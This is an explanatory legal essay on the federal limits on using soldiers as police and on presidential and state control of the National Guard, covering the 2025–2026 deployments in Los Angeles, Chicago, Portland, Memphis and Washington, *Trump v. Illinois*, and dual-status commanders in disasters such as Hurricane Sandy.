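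Invoking the Act does not put soldiers in charge of the courts. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that martial rule cannot exist where civilian courts are open and working.

### Equipment, federal property and elections

Sections 271 to 284 of Title 10 allow the military to help police in less direct ways. It can share information collected during normal operations, lend equipment and buildings, train officers, and maintain or operate some equipment. Section 275 requires the Secretary of Defense to prohibit soldiers from directly taking part in searches, seizures and arrests under these provisions, unless another law allows it. Section 282 permits more help in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction, and section 284 covers support against drug trafficking.

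Presidents also claim a protective power, which no statute grants. They argue that their duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed" lets them use troops to guard federal people, property and functions. Government lawyers rely mainly on *In re Neagle* (1890), a case about a marshal who shot a man who had attacked a Supreme Court justice. The Court remarked in passing that a president could surely send soldiers to protect the mail. William Rehnquist, then a Justice Department lawyer, relied on the same power in 1971 when protesters planned to block federal employees from reaching their offices.

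Few people object to soldiers guarding a federal building. It is harder to say whether the same power lets soldiers protect federal employees working elsewhere. If it does, as Breyer pointed out, a president could send troops with every tax agent and workplace inspector whose job carries some risk.

A separate criminal law, section 592 of Title 18, bars federal officials from sending troops or other armed men to a place where people are voting. The only exception is for force needed to repel "armed enemies of the United States". A conviction carries up to five years in prison and disqualifies the offender from federal office.

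### Los Angeles, June to August 2025

On 6 June 2025, immigration raids in Los Angeles set off protests, some of them violent. The next day, President Trump called National Guard members into federal service to protect federal personnel and property, but did not invoke the Insurrection Act. Defense Secretary Hegseth sent about 4,000 members of the California Guard and 700 Marines, who served together as Task Force 51. California sued, and Judge Breyer held a three-day trial in August.

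The evidence showed that the military knew the rule. At a briefing on 7 June, William Harrington, a senior task force official, said that Guard members could no longer enforce the law once they were in federal service, and everyone present agreed. Every soldier and Marine on the mission then received training, with slides that listed twelve forbidden functions.

But the troops also heard that four of the twelve (security patrols, traffic control, crowd control and riot control) fell under a "constitutional exception" for protecting federal property, personnel and functions. A witness testified that this instruction came "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department. At first nobody put it in writing. Meanwhile, an Army representative emailed federal agencies, advising them to replace "security" with "protection" in their requests for troops.

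Soldiers accompanied immigration officers on about 75% of their operations in and around Los Angeles until mid-July. They also went much further afield.

| Place and date | Troops | What they did | Threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mecca, 18 June | Over 300, with about 200 agents | Held a perimeter with riot shields during a raid on a marijuana farm | None specific |
| MacArthur Park, 7 July | About 80 | Blocked traffic while agents marched through the park in a "show of presence" | Planners expected crowds and gang members, but nobody resisted |
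| Carpinteria, 10 July | 100 to 120 | Blocked a road during a raid on a cannabis farm and turned away a woman with a megaphone | None specific |
| Camarillo, 10 July | About 80 | Kept people and vehicles away from another farm raid | A crowd was throwing rocks and damaging vehicles |

On 2 September, Breyer ruled that the Defense Department had willfully broken the Act. He found that troops had exercised compulsory power over the public through the roadblocks and perimeters, and had pervaded the work of the agents, whom they matched or outnumbered. A Marine had also put a veteran in plastic handcuffs for about 25 minutes at a federal building, but handed him to law enforcement officers as soon as they arrived. Breyer found this incident too isolated to break the Act.

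The injunction barred Hegseth and the department from using these troops in California for arrests, searches, patrols, traffic control, crowd control and similar work unless a valid exception applied. It did not cover Trump, because courts may lack the power to enjoin a president's official acts. The 300 Guard members still in Los Angeles could stay and protect federal buildings.

### The government's appeal

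In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Brief for Appellants* (2025), the government denied having argued that the Constitution lets a president ignore the Act. It argued instead that guarding federal agents is not law enforcement. Just as the Secret Service does not exercise the president's powers by protecting the president, it said, soldiers do not enforce immigration law by protecting the agents who do. The comparison works if the only question is whose job the soldiers are doing, but it works less well under the compulsion test, where what the soldiers do to everyone else on the street also matters.

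The government also argued that California had no right to sue. The Act is a criminal statute, and no court had used it to issue a civil injunction against the government in almost 150 years. Breyer answered that if the state could not sue, only the executive branch could enforce the Act against itself.

The third argument concerned section 12406 of Title 10, which lets a president federalize the Guard when "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws". The government read this as permission for Guard members to execute those laws themselves. The text partly supports that reading, since it refers to calling up enough members to "execute those laws". But Breyer thought this reading would leave the Posse Comitatus Act and the Insurrection Act with little effect, especially as an appeals court had already given Trump wide discretion to decide when the section applied. The Supreme Court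 read the section more narrowly in *Trump v. Illinois* that December.

The injunction had not taken effect by July 2026. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Newsom v. Trump*, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended it two days after the ruling. In January 2026 the court put the appeal on hold until it resolved two others about the federalization of the Guard. The government tried to drop those two appeals. The California Department of Justice objected in *Plaintiffs-Appellees' Opposition to Motion to Dismiss* (2026), noting that Trump had said of the withdrawn troops, "We will come back". According to Somin's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held on 23 October that the federalization itself was probably illegal. That decision did not settle whether soldiers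 may hold a perimeter around a raid.

### Who enforces the Act

Prosecutors have brought only a handful of known cases under the Act since 1878. They work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president, so they are unlikely to charge officials for following the president's orders. A later administration could bring charges, usually within five years, but the outgoing president can issue pardons first. Judges rarely exclude evidence that soldiers helped to collect, and in *Dreyer* the court let prosecutors use such evidence even though it found a violation.

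The Congressional Research Service concluded in 2018 that compliance with the Act ordinarily results from "military self-restraint". In practice, military lawyers interpret the Act, trainers teach it and officers expect one another to follow it. This self-restraint partly worked in Los Angeles. Major General Scott Sherman, who commanded the task force, objected to the first plan for MacArthur Park, which would have put military vehicles in the middle of a crowded park on Father's Day. The operation went ahead three weeks later with the troops around the edge. Gregory Bovino, a Homeland Security official, responded to the objection by questioning Sherman's loyalty to the country.

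Self-restraint failed when the legal advice changed. The troops had orders to report violations, but there is no record that any did, which is unsurprising if they believed the four functions were lawful. The advice may also protect the people who gave the orders. The government argues that "willfully" requires knowing the conduct is illegal, so officials who sincerely rely on a mistaken legal opinion commit no crime. Breyer rejected this defence, but a criminal court might accept it. An AI company that relied on its own lawyers to interpret its limits on deployment would have the same weakness.

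The lawyers are not independent of the Secretary either. In February 2025, Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force.

### Closing the gaps or leaving room for emergencies

Critics of the current law want Congress to define "execute the laws", allow states and individuals to sue, and extend the ban to Guard members who carry out federal missions under a governor's command. Most of all, they want a narrower Insurrection Act, since a president who invokes it can use soldiers as police even if Congress closes the other gaps.

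Those who want presidents to have more discretion to use troops at home can point to Little Rock in 1957. The governor of Arkansas had used the state's National Guard to keep nine Black students out of a high school. When a mob gathered at the school, President Eisenhower invoked the Insurrection Act, federalized the Arkansas Guard and sent about 1,000 paratroopers. If the law had required the governor's consent, Eisenhower could not have used troops to protect the students. The origin of the Posse Comitatus Act supports the same point, because removing federal soldiers from the South exposed Black voters to people intent on keeping them from the polls.

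This is a good argument against giving governors a veto, but it doesn't show that a president should be able to keep troops in a city indefinitely. In 2024 a group convened by the American Law Institute, with former officials from both parties, proposed letting the president act first but ending the authority after 30 days unless Congress renewed it. That would still allow a quick response like the one at Little Rock. But Southern senators might have blocked the renewal there, which could have endangered the students, so a time limit would need a rule that guarantees a prompt vote.

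Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Insurrection Act of 2025 that June. It would narrow the grounds for deploying troops, require Congress to approve all but short deployments, and let courts review the president's decision. The bill was still pending in 2026 and will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. The new Democratic majorities can reintroduce it, but Trump could veto it.

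## Governors, presidents and the National Guard

The federal ban on using soldiers as police applies to National Guard members only while the president commands them. A member who arrests a looter while under a governor's command may be doing her job, but the same arrest may break federal law once the president takes command. A dispute over who commands the Guard is therefore usually also a dispute over what it may do.

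### One soldier in three statuses

Suppose a sergeant in the Illinois National Guard is standing at a barrier in Chicago during a riot. If the governor called her out under state law, she is on state active duty. Illinois pays her, and she can detain people if Illinois law allows it.

In Title 32 status, the governor still commands National Guard members but the federal government pays them, a difference the public would not notice. Guard members do most of their routine training in this status. They can also serve in it on missions that the president or the Secretary of Defense requests, such as guarding airports after the September 11 attacks.

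If the president federalizes a National Guard member, she enters Title 10 status. She then takes orders from the president and the Secretary of Defense, and the governor can no longer send her home or move her to a flooded town. She cannot make arrests unless the Insurrection Act or another exception applies.

| Status | Who commands | Who pays | Does the Posse Comitatus Act apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
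| State active duty | Governor | State | No |
| Title 32 | Governor | Federal government | No |
| Title 10 | President | Federal government | Yes |

The sergeant therefore loses her police powers when the president takes command of her from the governor. If the governor is willing to cooperate, a president who wants Guard members to help the police does better to leave them in Title 32 status. Federalization is mainly useful when the governor refuses.

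### Section 12406 and the governor's part in it

Presidents have several ways to federalize the Guard. For the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan they mostly used a statute that applies in a declared national emergency. Section 12406 of Title 10 is the one that President Trump used for American cities in 2025. It has three triggers, which Somin quotes in full:

- **Invasion:** a foreign nation has invaded the United States or threatens to.
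- **Rebellion:** there is a rebellion, or a danger of one, against the authority of the federal government.
- **Inability:** the president cannot enforce federal law "with the regular forces".

If any of these conditions exists, the president may call up as many Guard members as he considers necessary to deal with it. Presidents had rarely relied on this power alone. Richard Nixon used an earlier version in 1970 to have Guard members sort mail during a postal strike.

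The section also requires that orders "shall be issued through the governors of the States". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, read this as requiring his consent when Trump called up the California Guard in June 2025. The administration replied that the state's adjutant general, the officer who runs its Guard, had issued the orders on Newsom's behalf, according to the Missoula Current. The Ninth Circuit sided with the administration that month. Hot Air's *Newsom Loses Bigly To Trump In the Ninth On Nat'l Guard* (2025) quotes the judges as writing that section 12406 "does not give governors any veto power". They noted that Congress knew how to give governors a veto, because it had done so in another section of Title 10.

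Governors' other veto concerns training, and the Supreme Court considered its limits in *Perpich v. Department of Defense* (1990). In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration was sending Guard units to train in Honduras, across the border from the civil war in Nicaragua. Since 1952, federal law had required a governor's consent to order Guard members to active duty when there was no emergency, and the governors of California and Maine refused to give it. Congress responded in 1986 by barring governors from withholding consent because they objected to the location, purpose, type or schedule of training abroad.

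Governor Rudy Perpich of Minnesota sued, arguing that the Constitution reserves the training of the militia to the states. All nine justices ruled against him. The Court reasoned that because Guard members also enlist in a federal reserve, they stop being part of the state militia while on federal active duty. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that they have a civilian hat, a state militia hat and an army hat, and wear only one at a time. Governors could still refuse if the training would leave them short of troops in a local emergency, but only because Congress allowed it.

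After *Perpich*, a governor who wants to keep the Guard at home must find a veto in a statute or show that the president has not met the statutory conditions for calling up the Guard, because governors have no general constitutional veto.

### How closely judges may look

Judges have two old precedents on whether they can check such conditions, and the precedents point in different directions.

Jacob Mott, a New York militiaman, ignored a call-up during the War of 1812. When a marshal seized some of his property to pay the resulting fine, Mott sued, arguing among other things that the conditions for a call-up had not existed. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the authority to decide whether an emergency has arisen "belongs exclusively to the President". The justices worried that soldiers would debate the facts while an enemy approached. That reasoning applies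 much more strongly to a militiaman who refuses to fight the British than to a state government that challenges a call-up over a protest in court.

In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the Supreme Court ruled against a governor, again unanimously. Ross Sterling of Texas had declared martial law in the East Texas oil fields in 1931, although there had been no riot there and the courts were open. He used the Guard to limit how much oil companies could pump, after federal judges had blocked similar limits from the state's regulators. The Court accepted that an executive who faces violence has a "range of honest judgment" about how to respond, but held that judges decide whether he has gone outside it.

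A judge who applies only *Martin* will almost always uphold a president's call-up. The president will still usually win if the judge also applies *Sterling*, but the judge will then ask whether an honest official could have believed the facts justified the call-up.

### Chicago and the meaning of "regular forces"

On 4 October 2025 Trump federalized 300 members of the Illinois National Guard to protect federal personnel and property around Chicago, where protesters were obstructing immigration agents. He federalized members of the Texas Guard the next day. He relied on a law that lets the president call up the Guard when he is "unable with the regular forces to execute the laws of the United ...". A district judge blocked both the federalization and the deployment. The federal appeals court in Chicago let Trump keep command of the troops but not deploy them, and the administration asked the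 Supreme Court to allow the deployment.

Both sides had told the appeals court that "regular forces" meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents. On that reading, the dispute was about whether the agents could cope. The justices asked for extra briefs on whether the phrase meant the regular military instead, and Illinois changed its position. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), an unsigned opinion for five justices refused the administration's request on 23 December. Its reasoning ran as follows:

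1. "Regular forces" probably means the regular military. To use the inability trigger, a president must therefore be unable to execute the laws with the Army and the other services.
2. Asking whether the military can execute the laws only makes sense where it could legally do so.
3. The Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids this, so the president probably has to identify a statutory or constitutional exception first.
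4. Trump had not invoked a statute that creates an exception. The administration relied instead on the president's claimed protective power over federal people and property.
5. But the administration also maintained that guarding them is not "executing the laws", which is why it thought the Posse Comitatus Act did not forbid it. The same words in section 12406 should normally have the same meaning. If guarding a building is not executing the laws, being unable to guard it does not set off the trigger.

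The administration had thus defined law enforcement narrowly to stay clear of one statute, and the narrow definition kept it from using the other.

On this reading, the inability trigger is a backup for when troops are already allowed to enforce the law but there are too few of them. That role is small, but it made more sense in the early 1900s, when Congress wrote the first version of the trigger and the regular Army was much smaller.

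Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but not with the last steps of the Court's reasoning. He would have ruled only that Trump had not yet determined that the military, as distinct from civilian officers, was unable to do the job. A president could fix that defect with a new memorandum, and Kavanaugh thought courts should defer heavily to such a determination.

Kavanaugh also worried about future emergencies. Suppose a mob gathers outside the federal courthouse in Philadelphia and threatens to attack the judges and burn the building. The police and court security officers are outnumbered, and regular troops can't arrive in time. By the majority's reasoning, he wrote, the president presumably still could not federalize the Guard under the inability trigger.

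The example is less alarming because Pennsylvania's governor could immediately send the same Guard members on state active duty. If the governor refused, the president could invoke the Insurrection Act, and Kavanaugh did not think the majority opinion limited that power. He also noted that the decision does not restrict the use of regular soldiers to protect federal property, and that it could lead presidents to use them more often. Governors might therefore keep control of their Guard but see more full-time soldiers in their cities.

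### The dissents

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas, objected that the Court had decided the case on an argument Illinois had given up. He also disputed the reading of "unable", arguing that people commonly use the word for legal obstacles as well as practical ones, as when a driver with a suspended licence is "unable" to drive to work. On his reading, a president whom the Posse Comitatus Act bars from using the Army to execute the laws would be unable to do so, and could call the Guard.

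That reading would reverse the ban's effect, because the law against using soldiers as police would become a reason to federalize more of them. Alito would reply that section 12406 is an act of Congress, so it can count as one of the exceptions the Posse Comitatus Act allows. He did not assume that the Act covers federalized Guard members, since it names the Army and the other services but not the Guard.

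Alito's best point is that, under the majority's reasoning, Guard members called up under the inability trigger could arrest immigrants but could not protect the officers making the arrests. This would reverse a long American tradition of being wary of soldiers who act as police but comfortable with soldiers who guard things.

Alito also thought the facts justified the call-up. More than 30 federal officers had been injured by early October. When civilian cars boxed in and rammed a Border Patrol vehicle, no units would respond, according to a Chicago police dispatch. In his view, the district judge owed the president's assessment at least some deference under *Martin* and gave it none.

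Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented separately, remarking that the statute "raises as many questions as it answers".

The ruling was preliminary. The Court heard no oral argument and decided only whether to suspend a temporary order while the case continued. It qualified its main conclusions with "likely" and expressly left open whether judges may review a president's findings under section 12406. Even so, Kavanaugh expected lower courts to treat the ruling as a precedent in similar cases unless the Court changed its mind. On 31 December, eight days after the decision, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Chicago, Los Angeles and Portland.

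### Los Angeles: the same call-up, judged twice

Trump's order of 7 June 2025 was the first to federalize a state's Guard without the governor's permission since 1965 (Fortune, 2025), when Lyndon Johnson used the Alabama Guard to protect civil rights marchers. On 12 June, Judge Breyer ruled that none of the legal conditions for federalizing the Guard existed in Los Angeles and that the protests "fall far short of rebellion" (OPB, 2025). He defined a rebellion as violent, armed, organised, open, and directed against the government as a whole.

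The Ninth Circuit suspended Breyer's order within hours. A week later, three judges, two of them Trump appointees, unanimously kept it suspended during the appeal. They rejected the administration's claim that courts could not review the call-up at all, but held that review must be "highly deferential", as Reason's *Ninth Circuit* (2025) quotes them. Protesters had thrown chunks of concrete at federal officers and used large bins as a battering ram against a federal building. The judges thought this was enough to meet the inability trigger, which in their view did not require law enforcement to be impossible. They did not decide whether there had been a rebellion.

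*Trump v. Illinois* undercut that reasoning, because the question was no longer whether civilian officers were struggling. The administration then tried to drop its appeal, which would have left the June 2025 opinion as the Ninth Circuit's last opinion on the Los Angeles call-up. The court refused (Moore, 2026, *9th Circuit Deals Trump Major National Guard Defeat*), and on 23 October 2026 it ruled against Trump two to one.

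The majority followed the Supreme Court on the inability trigger, then considered the rebellion trigger. It wrote that Trump's claim of a rebellion was not "a colorable assessment within a 'range of honest judgment'" (quoted in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump's Federalization of California National Guard Was Illegal*, 2026). The court took the phrase about honest judgment from *Sterling* and had also used it in June 2025. A president can still lose under a deferential test, then, if the facts supporting his claim are weak enough.

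Judge Jennifer Sung, who had also sat on the June 2025 panel, wrote the opinion. She pointed to the lack of evidence that the violent people were organised, according to a Courthouse News report reposted by the forum user LampLighter (2026) in *Court*. The violence had been sporadic or impromptu. A Trump appointee cast the deciding vote, and one judge dissented.

Somin, a law professor who had criticised the June 2025 decision, welcomed the narrow definition of rebellion and the limited deference. A broad definition would have let presidents federalize the Guard over almost any violent protest against a federal policy. Under the usual deadlines, the administration has until 7 December to ask the Ninth Circuit for a rehearing and until 21 January 2027 to ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

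The final ruling had almost no practical effect, because it came more than 16 months after the call-up and the troops had left. Whether the Guard operated in a city depended mostly on which side won the temporary ruling. In Los Angeles, the appeals court suspended the first order against Trump, and thousands of troops stayed for weeks. In Chicago, the judges kept their order in force, and the Guard never began its planned work.

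### Federal missions under a willing governor

The Supreme Court's decision concerns troops whom the president commands. A president who can find a willing governor does not need section 12406.

The main example is Memphis, where Trump set up a task force of federal agents and local police in September 2025. He asked Tennessee's Republican governor, Bill Lee, to contribute Guard members in Title 32 status, and Lee agreed. By mid-October, about 150 Guard members were working alongside some 700 federal agents, according to *Legisladores demandan al gobernador Bill Lee* (Miguel, 2025).

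The Posse Comitatus Act did not apply because Governor Lee commanded the troops, even though the president had asked for the mission and the federal government was paying for it. Critics see this arrangement as a way for presidents to get around the Act. Defenders reply that a governor can withdraw the troops at any time and must answer to the state's voters. That is a real safeguard, but Memphis is a hard case for it, because most of the city's voters are Democrats and Republicans control the state.

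State law can still limit a governor. The mayor of Shelby County, which includes Memphis, and several other local and state politicians sued Lee under Tennessee's constitution. The constitution allows the governor to call out the militia only in a rebellion or invasion, and only when the legislature declares that public safety requires it. Judge Patricia Moskal ordered the Guard to withdraw in November 2025 but gave the state five working days to appeal. The troops stayed during the appeal (Miguel, 2025, *El estado de Tennessee apelará el fallo*). Lee's office defended the deployment as a response to an emergency of violence in the city.

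A state appeals court heard the case in March 2026. By then the task force had made more than 6,700 arrests, according to *Corte estatal revisará demanda sobre presencia de la Guardia Nacional en Memphis* (Miguel, 2026). This figure is weak evidence of how much the Guard contributed, since police and federal agents did much of the work.

On 28 August 2026, Tennessee National Guard members halted their patrols for what the U.S. Marshals Service called "administrative work". The service could not say whether the patrols would continue in the long term, according to The Daily Memphian's *Tennessee National Guard members halt patrols Friday for ‘administrative work'* (2026).

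### Troops from another state

If a governor refuses, the president can look for troops elsewhere. The law distinguishes between two ways of sending one state's Guard into another state.

The president can federalize the troops first. Trump did this in Illinois, with members of the Texas Guard, and in Oregon. On 4 October 2025 Judge Karin Immergut, whom Trump had appointed, blocked the federalization of Oregon's own Guard. The administration responded by sending federalized members of the California Guard to Oregon and calling up members of the Texas Guard to follow them. The next day Immergut issued a second order that barred any federalized Guard members from deploying in the state, as she recounts in *Opinion and Order Granting Preliminary Injunction* (Immergut, 2025).

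A panel of the Ninth Circuit suspended the first order on 20 October, but eight days later the court threw out the panel's decision and voted to rehear the case before more judges (Murguia, Bybee and Tung (2025), in *State of Oregon v. Trump*). After a trial, Immergut made the ban on the Portland deployment permanent in November. The same conditions apply to troops from Texas as to troops from Oregon, so *Trump v. Illinois* rules out most deployments of this kind for now.

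The other way is to leave the troops under their own governor in Title 32 status. An emergency aid agreement among the states lets governors lend Guard members to each other, but only if the receiving state asks. It would not let the governor of Texas send soldiers to patrol Chicago against the wishes of the governor of Illinois. In December 2025 the federal appeals court in Washington remarked that a deployment of this kind would be "constitutionally troubling". The remark does not bind other courts, because the case was about the District of Columbia.

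### The District of Columbia

The mayor of Washington can ask the District's Guard for help but cannot order it out, because the president always commands it. In 1989 the Justice Department concluded that the Posse Comitatus Act does not apply to the D.C. Guard when it acts as a militia. The president can therefore both command the troops in Washington and use them alongside police. Federalizing a state's Guard does not normally allow the president to do both.

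This arrangement can also delay help. When a mob attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021, the Capitol Police chief called the D.C. Guard's commander, Major General William Walker, at 1:49 p.m. Walker testified that Pentagon approval did not reach him until 5:08 p.m. A state governor can send the state's Guard without federal approval. Some members of Congress have since proposed giving D.C.'s mayor the same power over the D.C. Guard that governors have over theirs.

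In August 2025 Trump declared a crime emergency in the capital and deployed the D.C. Guard. Several Republican governors sent troops in Title 32 status, bringing the total above 2,000. Phil Scott of Vermont, also a Republican, refused. His refusal did not stop the mission, because the president needed only some governors to agree. A rule that lets AI developers get a model approved by any one of several regulators would have the same weakness.

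The District sued, arguing that the out-of-state troops were under federal control in practice, whatever their formal status, and were unlawfully acting as police. In November 2025 Judge Jia Cobb ruled that the deployment was probably illegal. She found that the president could not use the D.C. Guard for general crime deterrence unless the city asked, and that Title 32 did not authorise bringing in other states' troops for that work.

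The appeals court suspended Cobb's ruling in December, before it took effect. The judges thought the president probably has a special power to mobilise the Guard in the capital, because Congress created the District, which is not a sovereign state. The court heard the full appeal on 14 October 2026, more than 14 months after the patrols began, and questioned the administration about the legality of the deployment, according to AP (2026). The case still appears to be undecided. If the administration wins, a president could keep soldiers sent by willing states on patrol in Washington as long as their governors agree and Congress pays.

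## Dual-status commanders

After a large hurricane, a governor's National Guard and the president's soldiers often work in the same streets. If they answer to separate commanders, they may send two units to one shelter and none to another. Since 2004, the states and the federal government have sometimes put a single officer, called a dual-status commander, in charge of both forces. The governor still commands the state troops and the president the federal ones, but both send their orders through that officer.

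### One officer with two appointments

Section 325 of Title 32 normally ends a Guard member's state duty when federal duty begins, but since 2003 it has had an exception for officers. The U.S. Code's *Relief from National Guard duty when ordered to active duty* (2023) allows an officer to keep her state position while on federal active duty if the president authorises it and the governor consents.

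Conversely, section 315 lets a regular Army or Air Force officer accept a second commission in a state's Guard, with the president's permission. In April 2011 President Obama delegated the president's part in both procedures to the Secretary of Defense, in a memorandum that the U.S. Code's *Title 32—National Guard* reproduces. Most dual-status commanders are Guard officers.

The governor and the Secretary work out the details in a written agreement. Under the National Governors Association's *Memorandum of Agreement*, a model for all states, they exchange letters for each operation, naming the officer, the operation, the area, the expected duration and, where possible, a successor. In an emergency, they can agree orally and sign later.

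| | State chain | Federal chain |
|---|---|---|
| Source of orders | Governor, through the head of the state's Guard | President, through the Secretary of Defense and a combatant commander |
| Troops | Guard members on state active duty or in Title 32 status | Regular troops, reservists and federalized Guard members |
| Agencies they support | State | Federal |
| Discipline | State military law | Federal military law |

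The commander may never pass a federal order to state troops or a state order to federal troops, so she can normally order only the state troops to make arrests. She must make clear whether she is acting in her federal or state capacity and put it in writing as soon as she can.

A dual-status commander also needs staff who know both state and federal rules. U.S. Northern Command's *Guard leaders discuss contingency dual status commanders concept at JFHQ NCR* describes a 2010 plan for a pool of federal officers to serve as deputies and a federal support staff that could grow with the disaster.

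### Two governments and one unit of helicopters

Suppose a hurricane hits the coast, and the dual-status commander has four helicopters from the regular Army and eight from the state's National Guard, whose crews are on state active duty. The governor wants the Guard helicopters to evacuate an island hospital, but the president wants them to carry engineers to a failing federal dam.

The crews must follow the governor's order because they are state troops. The president's order reaches the commander through the federal chain of command, so she cannot give that order to the crews. She can, however, send the four Army helicopters to the dam.

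Under the model agreement, a dual-status commander should tell both governments as early as possible about any conflict between her state and federal chains of command, and both governments must help resolve it. In the meantime, she keeps using state troops for state missions and federal troops for federal ones. If an order seems unlawful, she must consult a military lawyer from each chain before carrying it out. If that does not settle the matter, she asks both governments for guidance.

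The two governments would probably compromise. The governor might release three helicopters once the sickest patients were out, or the Secretary might find more elsewhere. If neither gave way, the president could try to federalize the Guard crews, but would need a statute that allowed it. Either government could also end the officer's dual status immediately. A Guard officer would then command only state troops, and the Army helicopters would need a new commander.

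If all twelve helicopters belonged to the Army, the governor could only ask for them. A dual-status commander has no power to settle a dispute over helicopters, but she is likely to spot it early because both sides' requests come to her.

### From party conventions to hurricanes

The first dual-status commanders ran security and support for events planners had known about for months. In July 2004 President George W. Bush let the Secretary of Defense authorise them for that summer's party conventions and other suitable events. Ryan Burke and Sue McNeil, in the U.S. Army War College's *Toward a Unified Military Response* (2015), cite a 2013 Pentagon count of 23 authorisations, notably for political conventions, summits and sporting events.

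Hurricane Katrina in 2005 showed what could go wrong without a dual-status commander. Some 70,000 troops went to the Gulf Coast, but no single commander directed them, and units duplicated one another's work, according to *Sandy Response Reaffirms Value of Dual-status Commanders*, an article from DVIDS, the military's media service.

Even so, the Pentagon and the governors took years to agree on a remedy. The Pentagon wanted the power to call up federal reservists for disasters, which governors had opposed because they expected competing chains of command to cause confusion. In July 2011 the Council of Governors (2011), a panel that deals with the Pentagon on such matters, wrote to every governor that circumstances had changed because the Guard now had officers trained for dual status and states had a draft agreement to sign. It asked them to support the agreement and a bill that combined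 the reserve call-up with a preference for dual-status commanders.

The US defence authorisation act for 2012, which Obama signed on 31 December 2011, says that a dual-status commander "should be the usual and customary command and control arrangement" when state and federal forces support civil authorities together. It also says that in a major disaster, the governor should normally be the main civil authority that federal agencies support.

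The wording sets an expectation but does not impose a duty. Congress added that these provisions do not limit the power of the president, the Secretary or any governor to decide how to command their own forces. A governor who prefers to keep the two forces under separate commanders can therefore refuse a dual-status commander.

### The first unplanned test

Hurricane Sandy reached New Jersey on 29 October 2012, ten months after the act became law. Six states had authorisation for a dual-status commander, but only New York and New Jersey activated one. In New York, Brigadier General Michael Swezey of the National Guard took the job. The Guard force around New York City grew from about 2,300 in the first days to about 4,100 a week later.

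On the morning of 3 November, four and a half days after landfall, Swezey took control of active-duty troops who had come to pump out flooded subways and buildings. The wait was partly deliberate, since federal troops are supposed to come in only when state resources fall short. Swezey was the first dual-status commander to lead both state and federal forces in an unplanned emergency.

The next day, Marines from a ship offshore landed on Staten Island without Swezey's knowledge. Neither he nor the governor had asked for them. According to the U.S. Army War College study, the head of the Marine Corps had told them to get to New York and "do good", and a local port authority official had apparently asked them directly for help. Swezey at first wanted them to stop work and return to their ship, but after discussions among the generals, he took control of them whenever they were ashore. Residents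 welcomed the Marines, who cleared debris and later pumped out homes.

An Army Reserve unit also worked on the island without Swezey's knowledge. Its commander relied on immediate response authority, a Pentagon rule that lets officers help local officials for up to 72 hours when there is no time to get approval from higher authority. When the 72 hours ran out, the unit had to leave.

Swezey's legal authority covered only the troops that the two governments assigned to him, and federal commanders were in a hurry to send others. Obama had publicly promised not to tolerate red tape. On 2 November, Northern Command, the combatant command responsible for the region, told units to find missions and "not wait for mission assignment paperwork". Some federal officers had never heard of dual-status commanders. Participants disagreed afterwards about whether a general in New Jersey, who coordinated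 federal troops in both states, had been Swezey's superior.

General Charles Jacoby, then head of Northern Command, concluded that Hurricane Sandy had shown that the arrangement worked, according to DVIDS's *Northcom, FEMA Build on Hurricane Sandy Response Lessons*. His command's analysts were more critical, attributing some of the poor coordination to the storm's size and some to the decision to set aside the national disaster plan, according to MuckRock's *Report criticizes military's decision to abandon National Response Framework*.

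Burke and McNeil also praised much of the response, including the early placement of troops and the use of liaison officers, but made 15 recommendations. One was a requirement that any unit using immediate response authority in a dual-status commander's area notify the commander within three hours. They relied on 20 interviews, two focus groups and the military's own reports, so they are a good source on what confused people. It is harder to tell how much the arrangement improved on the separate chains of command used after Katrina, because Katrina was a much deadlier disaster and the military had since learned to send help sooner.

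Governments have kept using the arrangement. After Hurricane Harvey struck Texas in 2017, Defense Secretary Jim Mattis approved a dual-status commander at Governor Greg Abbott's request, according to The Cipher Brief's *Harvey tests post Katrina military response reforms*. During the COVID-19 response, the National Guard reported dual-status commanders in eight states, with ten more awaiting approval. Nearly 30 senior officers attended a training course in December 2024, where a Guard leader called dual-status command "increasingly part of our domestic operations", according to the National Guard. These appointments are good evidence that governors and the Pentagon find the arrangement acceptable, but they provide little evidence on whether help arrives faster.

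### Can one officer serve two governments?

Justice Stevens wrote in *Perpich* that Guard members wear only one of their hats at a time. A dual-status commander seems to wear two at once. According to the U.S. Army War College study, some critics think this violates the Constitution's division of power between the states and the federal government. In most states, the governor appoints the head of the Guard, who is the commander's superior on the state side. A president might therefore worry that the commander directing federal troops is too loyal to the governor, while the governor might worry that the commander also has to obey the president.

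Defenders reply that each order belongs to only one chain of command. The commander acts for the president when she sends Army pilots to the dam and for the governor when she sends Guard crews to the hospital. The rule that officers leave state duty when they enter federal duty is also in an ordinary statute, so Congress could add an exception. Because both governments must consent, neither can force a commander on the other.

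This is a convincing account of who has authority over each order, but it does not remove the commander's conflict of interest. She must decide which government's problem to address first and when to ask either government for more troops. She may also learn something from one government that it would rather keep from the other. The model agreement encourages both governments to let her share documents, but Pentagon rules still govern classified federal papers.

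The two sides also disagree about who should command federal troops who arrive under immediate response authority. Pentagon doctrine keeps these troops outside the dual-status commander's control. Supporters of changing this argue that a single commander is of little use if units can operate independently of her. Opponents answer that the troops are still in the president's chain of command, and that a Guard general should not gain command of them just because they entered her area. The deal over the Marines on Staten Island resolved the issue for that unit but did not set a general rule.

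No court appears to have decided whether dual-status command is constitutional. The consent requirement may help explain why, since a president or governor who objects can refuse or end the appointment instead of suing.

### Deployments that a governor opposes

Dual-status commanders had no role in the main disputes over troops in American cities in 2025. In Los Angeles, Major General Sherman led both the Guard and the Marines through the federal chain of command alone. Appointing a dual-status commander there, or in Illinois or Oregon, would have required the consent of a governor who opposed the deployment. The president also did not need a dual-status commander to direct troops already in federal service.

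In Memphis the governor was willing, but there was no federal military force for a dual-status commander to add to the state's troops.

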